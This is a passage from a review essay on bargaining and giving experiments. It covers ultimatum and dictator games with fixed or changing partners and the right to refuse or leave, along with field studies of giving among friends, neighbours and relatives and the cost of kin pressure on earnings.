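The design can therefore explain the conflicting results, but we cannot tell which feature mattered most, because matching, insurance and the number of rounds all differed between Classen's experiment and the one at UCLA. Classen's evidence is also limited. All 24 students who changed roles played one another, so a few selfish people could have influenced the whole session, and the two sessions with fixed roles differed significantly from each other for no clear reason. People at UCLA also gave less after a disappointing gift, but a player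 there could gain by being generous first, because they would probably have the same partner in the next round.

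## Laboratory experiments in which the receiver can refuse or leave

People usually offer more to a recipient who can refuse the money or decline to play. The recipient's earnings rise by less than the offers, because refused rounds pay nothing, and sometimes earnings do not rise at all. Keeping the same partner seems to add little and can lead to more conflict.

### Fixed opponents and tough bargaining

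In theory, two patient players in a repeated ultimatum game could settle on almost any division. Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, had the same two people play the game against each other repeatedly. They played more competitively than people do in the usual experiments, where opponents change, and more rounds ended in refusal. Slembeck found a significant number of "tough" players as well as the "fair" ones seen in earlier work. He concluded that the fairness in most ultimatum experiments depends partly on changing opponents.

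A pair that disagrees more often earns less in total, but the responder could still gain if offers rose enough. Suppose responders refuse strangers' offers of 42 coins 15% of the time, and so earn about 36 coins a round. If they refuse a fixed opponent 30% of the time, the average offer has to reach 51 coins for them to earn as much. Proposers who have become more competitive are unlikely to offer that much, so Slembeck's responders probably earned less than they would have against strangers.

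Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013), in *Learning (not) to yield*, explain that players who face the same opponent repeatedly clash because both have a reason to look tough in the early rounds. A proposer who keeps offering very little hopes that the responder will get used to it, while a responder who refuses anything below half hopes that the proposer will give in. Both lose the earnings from refused rounds, and they gain nothing in return if neither gives way. Abreu and Gul's model of reputation also predicts costly delay when each side might be obstinate, so the conflict does not have to come from anger or confusion.

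Responders are in a better position when only they can build a reputation. In *The nature of human altruism* (2003), Fehr and Fischbacher describe an ultimatum experiment in which responders met a new proposer each time. Responders demanded more when proposers knew the responders' past behavior than when nobody did. One refusal could influence many later proposers, who had no reputation of their own to defend. This fits the theoretical result that a player does best when they might be obstinate and the opponent is known not to be.

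Higher demands do not guarantee higher earnings, though. If a tougher reputation raises a responder's average offer from 40 coins to 45, the responder earns more only if they lose fewer than one round in nine to the extra refusals.

A responder could also commit in advance to refusing low offers. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain from having less freedom of choice. If a responder must refuse anything below 90 coins and the proposer knows this, a proposer who cares only about money will offer 90. Without the commitment, the same proposer would expect the responder to accept much less.

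Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, studied commitments of this kind in the laboratory. Responders used them, but less than the theory predicts. Their caution may be reasonable, since a commitment raises earnings only when the proposer concedes. A responder who has committed to refusing anything below 90 coins and is offered 60 gets nothing, whereas one who had only threatened to refuse could still accept.

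### Refusing out of resentment and refusing to teach

Responders may refuse a low offer because they resent it or because they want to change what the proposer offers later. *Fairness, Public Good, and Emotional Aspects of Punishment Behavior* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 2002) reports an experiment with 192 students in Bonn and Jerusalem that separated these motives. The proposer had 10 points and could either split them equally or keep 8 and offer 2. The responder could refuse the offer of 2 but not the equal split.

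Everyone played eight rounds in the same role and met each opponent only once. In half of the sessions, proposers saw immediately whether the responder had accepted. In the other half, they learned only their total earnings at the end, so they could not learn from refusals during the game. Even when proposers saw refusals, a refusal could help only the responders who met that proposer later, because the responder who refused would never meet the proposer again.

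When refusals were hidden, responders turned down 22.5% of low offers, which suggests that many people refuse simply because they find an offer unfair. When refusals were visible, the average across sessions was 40.6%. The extra refusals came mostly in the early rounds. In the visible sessions, the refusal rate fell from 39.8% in the first four rounds to 29.1% in the last four, and in the final two rounds it was almost the same as in the hidden sessions. A wish to teach proposers explains this pattern, since there is less to gain from teaching them near the end. Responders who simply enjoyed letting proposers know they had been punished would have had no reason to refuse less often in later rounds.

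The evidence for extra refusals is not very strong, and the difference between the two averages is only weakly significant. The difference is also smaller when we count all the low offers together, with 34% refused in the visible sessions and 22% in the hidden ones, because the group with the highest refusal rate received few low offers.

Proposers responded to visible refusals. After a refusal, 44% of them offered an equal split in the next round, compared with 11% after a responder had accepted a low offer. But the effect was often short-lived, since proposers followed 46% of their equal offers with a low one.

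By a rough estimate from these figures, responders as a group lost slightly more than they gained when one of them taught a proposer a lesson by refusing an offer. The responder who refused gave up 2 points, and the next offer became about 33 percentage points more likely to be equal. An equal offer is worth 3 points more than a low one, so the next responder gained about 1 point on average. Because proposers often went back to low offers, all later responders together would gain only about 1.7 points even in a long game, assuming that they accepted every offer.

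Responders can earn more if they refuse low offers often enough, because proposers who care only about money should switch to equal splits once they expect responders to refuse more than 37.5% of low offers. The results of individual sessions fit this reasoning. In the group that refused 80% of low offers, proposers made very few of them and responders earned an average of 3.9 points a round. Responders earned only 2.0 and 2.2 points in the groups that refused 40% and 43.5%, and 2.5 points in a group that refused only 10%. Accepting every offer would have guaranteed them 2 points. Abbink and colleagues caution that they had too few sessions to be sure of this pattern.

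The responders' average earnings, which can be worked out from the session results, were lower when proposers could see the refusals.

| | Refusals hidden | Refusals visible |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 50% | 36% |
| Low offers refused, all sessions combined | 22% | 34% |
| Responder's earnings per round | 3.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Proposer's earnings per round | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |

Proposers who would not see the response were more generous from the first round, when 71% of them offered an equal split, compared with 50% of those who would see it. Abbink and colleagues suggest that proposers who expected to learn from the response made low offers to test how low an offer responders would accept, while the others had no way to find out and so took the safe option.

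This makes it harder for a poor party to gain from repetition. In a single meeting, a rich party who isn't sure what the poor one will accept may offer half to be safe. If the two meet every week, the rich party can try a low offer first. The poor party then has to refuse often enough to show that low offers won't work, and each refusal costs it money.

### How responders change with experience

Dictators become less generous with practice, but responders do not seem to become easier to exploit. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which players met a new opponent each time. As responders gained experience, they became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger.

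Cooper and Dutcher compared these results with several theories. If responders cared only about how the money was divided, experience would not change their decisions. If they learned which decisions earned them more, they would gradually stop refusing, because accepting always pays more in a game against strangers. The data best fit theories in which people reward kind behaviour and punish unkind behaviour. Experienced responders earn more when most offers are high, because they refuse fewer of them, but lose more when most are low.

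In Abbink and colleagues' visible sessions, responders became less likely to refuse low offers. The two findings may not conflict, because those responders knew the game had only eight rounds, and some of their early refusals seem to have been meant to teach the proposers.

Avrahami and colleagues argue that the outcome of repeated play depends on whether responders start accepting low offers before proposers raise them, because once one side gives way, the other no longer needs to. Proposers have more reason to give way, because when a responder refuses an offer of 20 coins out of 100, the proposer loses 80 and the responder only 20.

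The experiment involved 128 students in Jena who had all taken part in ultimatum experiments before. In each of 100 rounds, the proposer offered part of 10 points while the responder stated the lowest amount they would accept. Each then saw the other's choice. On average, proposers offered 4.97 points and responders demanded 4.79. Pairs moved towards equal sharing over time, except in the last few rounds, when players became more tolerant of unequal divisions. Throughout the experiment, 27 of the 64 proposers always offered an equal share, and 21 of the 64 responders always demanded one.

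Judging by what the players were paid, they lost only about 3% of the available money to refusals, so responders earned nearly half of it. Dictators usually give recipients far less, but Avrahami and colleagues did not run a dictator game with the same students to measure the difference.

The computer formed groups of four proposers and four responders and matched players only within their group, so each responder met each proposer about 25 times. A refusal had a one in four chance of affecting the next offer that the same responder received, which gave responders some personal reason to be tough. But players did not know whom they were facing, so none could build the kind of individual reputation that led to conflict in Slembeck's pairs. Proposers also saw exactly how much the responder would have accepted, which made it easier to avoid a refusal next time.

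### Choosing whether to play

Responders in an ultimatum game see the offer before they decide whether to accept it, but people outside the laboratory often have to decide whether to deal with someone before they know how well that person will treat them. A worker choosing an employer, for example, may know only how the employer has treated others.

*Generosity motivated by acceptance* (Zisis, Di Guida and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 292 students at Tilburg University played what the paper calls the anticipation game. It lasted 30 rounds, with players keeping the same role and being randomly rematched each round. After three ordinary dictator games had given every dictator a record, recipients could see their dictator's last three gifts before deciding whether to play. If the recipient agreed, the dictator divided 10 coins and had to give at least one. Otherwise, neither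 player earned anything that round.

Dictators gave an average of about 4.2 coins in the anticipation game, where recipients could decline to play, and about 2.2 coins in a separate 30-round dictator game where recipients could not decline. Recipients in the anticipation game agreed to play 83% of the time. When they could also see how often others had declined to play with the dictator, they agreed 89% of the time, and gifts were about the same.

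Multiplying gifts by acceptance rates gives a rough estimate of recipients' earnings. Recipients averaged about 3.5 to 3.7 coins a round when they could decline and 2.2 when they could not, an increase of more than half. Dictators' earnings fell from about 7.8 coins to around 5. Recipients gained only about half of what dictators lost, because neither side earned anything in rounds that the recipient declined.

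Most of the additional giving was strategic. In the last round, when their record no longer mattered, dictators gave only as much as in the ordinary dictator game. Recipients always agreed to play with dictators who had given at least half on average. Such a dictator kept 5 coins a round, about as much as the average dictator earned when refused rounds are counted. A selfish dictator therefore had little to gain by giving less than half before the last round.

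The recipients' power depended on knowing the dictator's record. In another version, recipients had only a 50% chance of seeing it each round, and dictators knew whether they had. The average gift fell to 3.5 coins. Dictators gave less to recipients who had not seen their record, but still more than in the ordinary dictator game, because later recipients might see the gift. Recipients agreed to play about as often as before, so they earned roughly 2.9 coins a round. Their gain was about half as large as when they always saw the record.

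Zisis and colleagues also built a model in which more successful strategies spread through a population. The model matched the range of gifts in the experiment better when a dictator's success depended on both the current payoff and being accepted in the next round. But several sets of assumptions could produce a similar fit, so the fall in giving in the last round is more direct evidence that dictators were thinking ahead.

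### When groups can stay together

Recipients in the anticipation game could not keep a generous dictator, because the computer matched them with someone new in the next round. Several of the same researchers used an experiment with 400 people in Cologne to test whether lasting relationships have an additional effect (Di Guida, Han and colleagues, *Repeated Interaction and Its Impact on Cooperation and Surplus Allocation*, 2021). Each group had two dictators, who received 10 coins each per round, and two recipients, who split the dictators' combined gifts equally. As before, roles were fixed, a dictator had to give at least one coin and the game lasted 30 rounds.

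In one condition, the groups changed every round and nobody could refuse to play. In the other two, anyone could refuse from the fourth round onwards after seeing the dictators' last three gifts, and a single refusal left all four group members with nothing for that round. Groups changed every round in one of these two conditions and stayed together until someone refused in the other. The table excludes the €5 that participants received regardless of how they played.

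| Condition | Average gift out of 10 coins | Recipient's total earnings | Dictator's total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right to refuse | 2.01 | €6.03 | €23.97 |
| Right to refuse, new group every round | 3.57 | €8.35 | €15.00 |
| Right to refuse, group lasts until someone refuses | 3.75 | €8.72 | €14.70 |

When groups changed every round, letting recipients refuse raised the average gift by 78% but raised their earnings by only 38%. Dictators lost almost €4 for every €1 that recipients gained, because refusals destroyed about 22% of the money.

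Keeping groups together raised a recipient's earnings by only €0.37 over the whole experiment. The statistical range around this difference is from about €1.10 less to nearly €1.90 more, so Di Guida and colleagues could have missed a moderate benefit. But they found no sign of the large benefit one might expect if a lasting relationship gave recipients much more power.

One likely reason is that dictators already had a record to protect. Even in the condition with new groups every round, the next recipients could see a dictator's last three gifts, so a stingy dictator risked a refusal whether or not they met the same people again. A break-up also cost a dictator only one round's earnings, after which the computer provided a new group. A refusal in the other condition cost the same. In theory, a threat to leave is stronger when the other side has more to lose, and these dictators could quickly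 replace anything they lost when a relationship ended.

Although the averages were similar, groups differed widely. In the condition where groups could last, 141 groups broke up the first time their members could refuse, while four stayed together from the fourth round to the end. Recipients who belonged to at most four groups earned about €11.90, but those who belonged to nine or more earned about €6.20, hardly more than recipients who had no right to refuse.

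This does not prove that leaving was a mistake, since some recipients moved often because they kept meeting stingy dictators. But their standards also mattered, because recipients who changed groups often were more likely than others to refuse when dictators had given the same amounts in the past. A demanding recipient could break up a group without finding a better one, and each attempt cost a round's earnings.

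Dictators also did better in stable groups. Those who belonged to at most four groups gave about 1.5 coins more per round than those who belonged to nine or more, yet earned about €3.70 more in total. A model that Di Guida and colleagues fitted to the data suggests that the most generous dictators were mainly afraid of refusals, and that groups lasted longest when such dictators met undemanding recipients. In the last round, dictators whose recipients could refuse no longer gave more than the others, which supports the first part of this explanation.

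The size of the groups may have weakened the recipients' position, because a recipient could not punish a stingy dictator without also punishing a generous one and costing the other recipient a round's earnings. A poor person dealing with one rich person would not have this problem, but might find that person much harder to replace.

### Rich givers and poor responders

Most of these experiments involved students and did not vary their wealth outside the game. In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy recruited people who had at least €1 million in the bank and let them divide money with people on low incomes. In a one-shot dictator game, the millionaires gave an average of 71.4% of the sum. When the recipient could refuse, they offered an average of 63.9%. The right to refuse therefore reduced the recipient's average share by at least 7.5 percentage points, since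 any refusals would have lowered it further.

According to Smeets and colleagues, the offers differed because the millionaires treated the game as an opportunity to give when they had complete power over the money, but as a strategic interaction when the recipient could punish them. This would explain a result that ordinary altruism does not. Someone who wants a poor person to have 71 coins has no obvious reason to offer less when that person can refuse, since a smaller offer is usually more likely to be refused.

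But other explanations also fit the average gifts. A millionaire might think that someone who can refuse needs less protection, or would find a very generous offer patronising and turn it down. Avrahami and colleagues cite several studies in which some responders refused offers that were too generous. The sum was also trivial for a millionaire, so the result may not apply to gifts that a rich person would notice.

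The threat of refusal is very unlikely to have influenced these offers in the usual way, because responders rarely refuse half and the millionaires were already offering well over half. A right of refusal helps the receiver more when the giver would otherwise give little.

The millionaires also played only once, so a recipient could not refuse one offer to get a better one later, and the millionaires could not become less generous with practice, as the students in Magdeburg did. If a rich person's gifts fell from 71 coins to 20 over several rounds, a right of refusal could make the later offers larger than they would otherwise be, even if it made the first one smaller. An experimenter would have to repeat both games with the same pairs to find out.

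### Whether poorer responders refuse more

The effect of a right to refuse also depends on whether a poor responder is willing to use it, and two sets of experiments on this had opposite results. Bratanova and colleagues (2016), in *The rich get richer, the poor get even*, led participants to think of themselves as relatively rich or poor, and those who felt poorer refused unequal divisions more often. Ding and colleagues (2017), in *The rich are easily offended by unfairness*, found that richer participants refused unfair offers more often.

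Both results are plausible. A poor person may resent inequality more, especially when it adds to an existing disadvantage, but a rich person can better afford to turn money down. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether an experiment changes participants' sense of their own wealth or the money they actually have to spend. In either case, refusing an offer in a one-shot game reduces the responder's earnings.

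Experiments with larger sums give a better idea of how real need might affect bargaining. In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (1998), Slonim and Roth had people in Slovakia bargain over 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, equal to about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Beginners behaved much the same whatever the sum. Over repeated rounds, however, responders refused less often when more money was at stake, and proposers dividing larger sums gradually learned to offer a smaller share.

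Responders' share of the money did not necessarily fall as much as the offers did, because they refused less often and so had fewer rounds without pay. If the average offer fell from 45% to 42% while the refusal rate fell from 15% to 8%, responders would still get about 38% or 39% of the total either way. They earned far more money when the sums were larger.

A given sum represents more hours' wages to a poor responder than to a rich one, so Slonim and Roth's results suggest that poor responders will refuse less often. In their experiments, though, the sum was large for both players, so a refusal also hurt the proposer. When the proposer is much richer than the responder, a refusal may deprive the responder of a week's food without the proposer noticing the loss.

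## Field experiments among friends, neighbours and relatives

In most of the experiments described so far, the players had no relationship outside the laboratory. Other researchers have studied friends, neighbours and relatives, who keep meeting after the experiment ends. These people usually give a little more when the recipient will find out who gave. Relatives also get money by asking for it and making refusal unpleasant, and some people give up part of their income to avoid such requests.

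A researcher can use a one-shot dictator game to measure how a future relationship affects giving. Suppose a student gives a friend 12 coins if the friend will never learn who gave them, and 16 if the friend will find out. The friend has no move in the game, but can later return the favour or hold a grudge. But some of the extra 4 coins may come from a general wish to look generous. If the student also gives a distant acquaintance 3 more coins when the acquaintance will find out, only 1 of the 4 coins is due to the friendship.

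### Friends at Harvard

Leider and colleagues used this method with students at Harvard. They asked everyone in two dormitories to list their ten best friends, and paid a small reward when a friend listed them back. Of the 806 students, 569 took part, and the researchers used their lists to work out in detail who knew whom. A few months later, 181 students divided 50 tokens with several others, whose names they saw. Some of these recipients were close friends, and others were connected to the giver only through a chain of friends. The givers also divided tokens with an unnamed student from their dormitory.

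Each giver made every decision twice, once for the case where neither student would learn which decision the experimenters had paid for, and once for the case where both would. They paid for one of each giver's 36 decisions, chosen at random, so it was hard to work out from the payment who had given what.

The value of a token also varied. It could be worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver, the same to both, or a third as much. In the table, a distant student is four friendships away from the giver.

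| Value of a token to giver and recipient | Friend, giver anonymous | Friend, giver identified | Distant student, giver anonymous | Distant student, giver identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 cents | 19.2 tokens | 24.3 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| 20 and 20 cents | 12.0 | 16.3 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| 30 and 10 cents | 8.0 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

Leider and colleagues estimated the effect of friendship with a statistical model that allows for the many students who gave nothing. When giving tripled the money, friendship added about 9 tokens to an anonymous gift, or 52% of the average anonymous gift to an unnamed student (17.4 tokens). Identifying the giver added a further 24% for friends, beyond what it added for distant students. By this measure, directed altruism mattered about twice as much as the prospect of future dealings.

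The size of the first effect depends on which strangers friends are compared with. In the simple averages, friends received 57% more than named distant students but only 10% more than unnamed ones. Students gave more to someone they knew nothing about than to a named student they barely knew.

When a token was worth the same to both students, the two estimates were 52% and 21%, almost the same as before. When giving reduced the total, directed altruism was large, at 95% of the small gifts that unnamed students received. But identifying the giver no longer helped friends more than others, with an estimate of −7% that was indistinguishable from zero.

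Leider and colleagues conclude that future dealings increase gifts to friends only when giving creates extra value, as their model of enforced reciprocity predicts. The result for tokens worth the same to giver and recipient fits this less well, unless the friends needed money only temporarily. A wish to impress friends would explain that result, but not why there was no extra effect when a token lost value by being given, unless givers thought that wasting money would not impress anyone.

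The effect of mutual friends also supports enforced reciprocity. Someone who fails to return a favour may lose both the giver and their mutual friends, so having friends in common makes repayment more likely. When giving tripled the money, identified givers were more generous to friends with whom they had more connections. The time the two spent together made no significant difference, so the explanation is not simply that close companions have more friends in common.

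The recipient gains less from these extra gifts if they have to repay them. When giving tripled the money, identified givers passed a friend about 5 more tokens than anonymous givers did. This cost the giver 51 cents and brought the friend $1.54. If the friend later repaid the 51 cents, they would still be about $1 better off. Leider and colleagues did not observe what the students did for each other afterwards, so they could not measure the recipient's net gain.

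In another experiment, 695 Harvard students started with $45 and stated how much they would pay for someone else to receive $30. Anonymous givers would pay an average of $12.77 for a close friend and $7.68 for a student four friendships away. In a separate group, whose recipients would learn of their decision, the averages were $14.54 and $8.83. The estimated extra effect of being identified to a friend was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Identified givers again paid more for people with whom they shared more connections.

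Generous students also did well as recipients, because generous people tend to have generous friends. Close friends of the most generous students would pay about $5 more for them than close friends of the most selfish students would. Once Leider and colleagues accounted for the friends' own generosity, the recipient's generosity made no difference. Servátka's dictators, who knew nothing else about the recipient, seemed to respond more to a good record than these friends did.

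### Neighbours in Paraguay and Jakarta

Ligon and Schechter (2011), in *Motives for Sharing in Social Networks*, ran a similar experiment in fifteen Paraguayan villages, where gifts and informal loans help households through bad times. University students, by contrast, seldom depend on one another for food or medicine. In each of four dictator games, 371 people received 14,000 guaraníes, slightly less than a day's farm wage. The experimenters doubled any money a player gave away.

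The gift went to a household drawn at random from the village in two of the games, and to a household the giver chose in the other two. In one game of each pair, the recipient would learn the giver's name. To hide the identity of anonymous givers, the experimenters added a random sum to every gift and delivered all of a household's anonymous gifts in one envelope.

| Average gift in Ligon and Schechter, in thousand guaraníes | Random household | Household chosen by the giver |
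|---|---|---|
| Giver anonymous | 5.08 | 5.39 |
| Giver identified | 5.47 | 5.93 |

Ligon and Schechter use the differences between these averages to separate four motives. Givers passed on 5.08 thousand guaraníes, or 36% of the money, to a random household that would never know who they were. This baseline reflects general benevolence, and perhaps a wish not to waste the chance to double the money. Letting givers choose the recipient added 0.31 thousand, which the researchers attribute to directed altruism. Telling a random household who the giver was added 0.38 thousand, which the researchers attribute to fear of social sanctions or hope of social approval.

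These three amounts add up to 5.77. The average gift to a chosen household that would know the giver was 0.15 higher. Ligon and Schechter attribute this difference to reciprocity, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. The two self-interested motives, sanctions and reciprocity, make up only about 9% of the average gift in that game.

Reciprocity added about 0.77 among the 86 givers who said it was important that the recipient would know who had given, but nothing among the 153 who chose a household because it needed money. Those 153 gave more out of directed altruism instead, and more when a random household would know their name. The theory would predict this pattern, since a needy household may be unlikely to repay, but the difference between these 153 people and the whole group could be due to chance.

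Ligon and Schechter also asked about gifts within the village over the previous year. Households that had given more scored higher on reciprocity in the experiment and, if anything, slightly lower on sanctions. Benevolence and directed altruism did not predict how much a household had given. They infer that self-interest explains much more of real giving than of giving in the experiment.

That inference needs some caution, because the reciprocity score combines gifts from all four games. Adding up the estimates for the four motives shows that real gifts were almost unrelated to gifts in the last game, the one most like real giving, where the giver chose the household and the household would know who gave. People who gave more in real life scored higher on reciprocity because they gave slightly less in the two games that the calculation subtracts. Being known to a chosen household seems to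 have mattered more to them, but they were no more generous overall.

The experiment may also understate reciprocity. In a small village, people may have suspected that the recipient would guess who the giver was, and so given generously even when their names were secret. Ligon and Schechter also found that people tended to choose households they had given to before, which suggests that many gifts in the experiment continued an existing relationship.

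Ado and Kurosaki (2014), in *Motives for Sharing in Developing Countries*, ran the same four games with 39 people in a neighbourhood on the edge of Jakarta. Each person received 50,000 rupiah per game, about half a day's unskilled wage. The average gift was 26% of the money when the giver was anonymous and the household was random, and 32% when the giver was identified and had chosen the household. When givers chose the household, identifying them raised the average gift by about 1,900 rupiah, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

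In Ado and Kurosaki's experiment, people who raised their gifts more when the recipient would know who the giver was had also received more gifts in real life. The link with gifts they had given in real life was weaker, and chance could explain it once Ado and Kurosaki controlled for other household characteristics. They tested dozens of statistical relationships with only 39 people, so the replication offers modest support for the finding from Paraguay.

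### When friendship makes no difference

Friendship had little effect on the one-shot games in *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?*, in which 51 pairs of students played for course credit. Dictators gave an average of 47 out of 100 coins to partners they barely knew and about 3.5 coins more to close friends, with an uncertainty interval from 4.5 fewer to 11.5 more. Ultimatum offers were about 50 coins in both groups.

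The coins were worth no money, which may be why even strangers gave nearly half. That left little room for friends to give more. Players also never learned what their partners had given them, so they could not return favours. With only 15 pairs of close friends, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The same pairs also played the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of coins and end the game or pass it to the other player. The pot started at 100 coins and doubled with each pass, and whoever took it kept 65%. Strangers ended the game after about two rounds on average, while close friends played about 1.5 rounds longer. The study concludes that friendship matters when a player has to predict what a particular partner will do next.

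However, passing carried hardly any risk in this version. Someone who took the first pot received 65 coins, but someone who passed would receive 70 even if the partner took the next pot immediately. Strangers who took the pot early therefore probably wanted to end up with more than their partner, or misunderstood the game. The result is evidence that friends compete less with each other than strangers do. It is weaker evidence that friends do each other costly favours in the hope of repayment.

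### Paying to hide money from relatives

Nobody in these experiments asked the giver for anything. In ordinary life, a relative who hears about someone's good luck may ask for a share, and the rest of the family may disapprove of a refusal. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, measured how much people in western Kenya would pay to avoid this pressure. Such requests were common there. In the previous three months, 42% of participants' households had received a request for a gift or loan.

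Jakiela and Ozier gathered an average of about 83 people in a school in each of 26 villages. They gave half of them 80 shillings, or about $1, and the other half 180 shillings. Everyone knew that there were two amounts, but not who had received which. Participants could keep the money or invest any part of it, with an even chance of getting back five times their stake or nothing.

Some participants could keep their results private, but others had to announce how much they had invested and whether they had won. Nobody had to reveal how much they had kept. Someone with 180 shillings could therefore hide the larger sum by investing no more than 80, which a person with the smaller sum could also have invested.

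Hiding the money this way was expensive because each shilling invested returned 2.5 on average. A woman who would have invested 100 shillings but limited herself to 80 gave up 30 shillings of expected income to hide the extra 100.

Women with the larger sum were more likely to stay within the limit when they had to announce their results, but men were not. The effect was strongest among women who had relatives in the room. Jakiela and Ozier estimate from the women's choices that they expected to lose a little over 4% of any income that others could see, and nearly twice as much if relatives were present. They call this expected loss a "kin tax". A husband's presence had no direct effect, and unmarried women behaved similarly, so the women were probably not just hiding money from their husbands.

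Other participants could pay between 10 and 60 shillings to avoid making the announcement, and they decided after learning how their investment had turned out. Of those who had enough money, 30% paid, giving up 15% of their earnings on average. Shyness does not explain why they paid, because they could have asked a member of the research team to make the announcement for them. They presumably expected the announcement to leave them at least as badly off as paying would, through lost money or unpleasantness. Some people therefore seem to have felt much more pressure than the average estimate of 4% suggests.

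Villages where women hid more money also had fewer household assets and fewer people in skilled or formal jobs, and their farmers were less likely to use fertiliser. Social pressure might discourage people from investing, but people in poorer villages might also have more reason to ask for help. The money in the experiment was also a windfall, and relatives might feel less entitled to earned wages.

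### Factory workers who could protect a pay rise

Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Tax*, studied earned income over a much longer period. Their participants were 474 full-time cashew peelers, nearly all women, at two factories in Côte d'Ivoire. The factories paid by the amount peeled, so workers could earn more by coming in more often or peeling faster. On average, they gave between a quarter and a third of their income to people outside their household.

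Seventy-seven percent of the workers surveyed agreed that relatives and others would ask for help more often if someone started earning more through hard work. Most also thought people would disapprove of a worker who refused to share the extra money. Workers could refuse more easily if they had no cash, so some bought household goods straight after payday.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of workers a private savings account that would stay locked for nine months. The factory paid into it only what a worker earned above a threshold, which had to be at least her previous average pay. She received the rest in cash as before. A worker could therefore protect a pay rise from requests, but not the wages she was already earning.

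About 43% of workers offered an account opened one. Everyone offered an account, including those who didn't open one, earned on average 9.4% more than the other workers, or roughly 29 cents a day at the average daily wage of about $3.10. Attendance rose by 6.5%. The two groups' earnings had differed before the experiment, but Carranza and colleagues found that this did not explain the result.

An account like this could also help people who find it hard to save. To test for this, Carranza and colleagues later offered some workers the same private account and others a public version that their relatives and friends would know about. If a worker saved in the public account, the bank would text people she knew, including shortly before the money became available. Among workers offered the public account, 14% accepted it, compared with 60% for the private one. Workers offered the private account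 earned 8.8% more than those offered the public one. In both experiments, the effect was concentrated among workers who had reported more pressure to share.

The researchers describe the pressure as a tax on extra earnings. They inferred its rate from the rise in earnings and from evidence on how strongly people respond to higher pay. A tax of 9–13% would explain the result if the factory workers responded as strongly as other low-paid workers seem to, but it would have to be about 40% if they responded as weakly as workers in most studies, which come mainly from richer countries.

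Relatives may not receive all of the estimated tax, because it also includes the unpleasantness of refusing them. On average, workers who earned 100 francs more than others gave away only about 5 francs more. This comparison does not show how much one worker would give after a pay rise, but it suggests that relatives receive less from extra earnings than the estimated tax implies.

The private accounts did not reduce how much workers gave others. Relatives seem to have lost nothing when workers protected their extra earnings, because workers without that protection mostly did not earn the extra money. Relatives who press workers for money can therefore get a large share of existing wages but little or none of a possible pay rise. If relatives could credibly promise to ask for less of any increase, both sides might be better off.

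### Why sharing does not always discourage work

In an experiment with 536 people in 16 villages in rural Mexico, participants worked just as hard when they had to give away what they earned (Alger, Juarez and colleagues, 2018, *Do informal transfers induce lower efforts?*). Greater effort at a task gave them a better chance of a bonus. In some games they kept any bonus they won. In others, half had to give part or all of it to someone else, while the other half received money from someone else if they failed to win.

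The experimenters fixed these transfers at a third of the bonus in half of the villages and at the full bonus in the others. Participants did not reduce their effort on average, even when they had to give away the whole bonus. Those who would receive the full bonus if they failed did not reduce their effort on average either, although effort could not increase their income. This goes against the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people do less for themselves when they expect help.

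Participants always played the games without transfers first, so practice might have concealed a fall in effort in the later games. Alger and colleagues corrected for this and still found no decline. Most of their estimates of the effect of transfers on effort were positive, though few were even marginally significant. They conclude that participants must have got some satisfaction from giving, or from not being a burden to others. Some may also have worked because the experimenters had asked them to.

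By design, the Mexican experiment left out most of what makes requests from relatives hard to refuse. The players were anonymous, nobody could ask for more, and the task was short. The factory workers had to keep up their effort for months and knew that higher earnings could bring more requests. The results are compatible if people are willing to work for others but dislike having no control over how much others ask for. Alger and colleagues also note that the villages hold land communally, which might have made their participants unusually public-spirited.

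Pressure may also depend on whether people think hard work entitles someone to keep more. Jakiela (2014), in *How Fair Shares Compare*, tested this with 533 villagers in western Kenya and a group of students at Berkeley. The sum depended on a die roll in some dictator games and on how much work one player had done in others. The dictator divided either their own money or the recipient's.

The students responded strongly to who had done the work, but the villagers showed little respect for earned income. They gave slightly less of their own money when they had worked for it, but the difference was only marginally significant. When they divided the recipient's money, they left the recipient less if it had been earned than if it came from luck. Kenyans with more education, and those in villages closer to a paved road, left recipients about the same in both cases and tended to reward recipients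 who had worked harder.

These results suggest that relatives in such villages may feel as entitled to someone's wages as to a windfall, which makes the Kenyan estimates of social pressure more relevant to ordinary income. They also suggest that the pressure might weaken with education and better roads. The evidence is limited because there were only 14 Kenyan villages and each took part in only one version of the game, so some of the differences between versions may reflect differences between villages.

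### Whether the money goes to poorer people

A relative who gets money is not necessarily poor. Jakiela and Ozier's participants had to hide their money before anyone could ask for it, so the experiment shows that women expected to lose some of it, but not who would have received it. The extra 100 shillings also went to people at random, so a woman who received it may have been poorer than the relatives she was hiding it from.

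In Côte d'Ivoire, most requests came from people who did not work at the factory, and 72% of what workers gave went to extended family outside the household. Those relatives may well have earned less. But the factories usually had unfilled jobs, and Carranza and colleagues point out that at least some of the people asking for money could have had the same job. If so, the workers were not simply sharing the luck of being employed. Some relatives might have been unable to work because of illness or childcare, and others might have preferred to rely on someone else's wages.

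The Paraguayan data allow a more direct test of whether relationships help people get more from the rich. Participants from richer households gave somewhat more than others to a random household that would not learn who they were, although the evidence for this is weak. But their gifts did not rise more than other people's when they could choose the recipient or when the recipient would know who they were. Ligon and Schechter also cite earlier work by Ligon on how part of the aid for poor households can end up with richer neighbours.

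A gift to someone who is clearly poorer may still be part of a longer exchange. Some of the young factory workers gave a large part of their income to their parents. If a mother paid for her daughter's schooling and now receives a third of the daughter's wages, part of that money is repayment, even if the mother is much poorer than her daughter.

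## Whether fairness in one-shot games is learned in repeated ones

Gifts between relatives are hard to separate from their shared history. A gift to a stranger in a laboratory may also reflect past relationships, if the giver learned to share in ones that lasted. Comparing one-shot and repeated games relies on people treating the one-shot game as one-shot. If they bring habits from repeated interactions into it, their gifts already include part of the effect of repetition.

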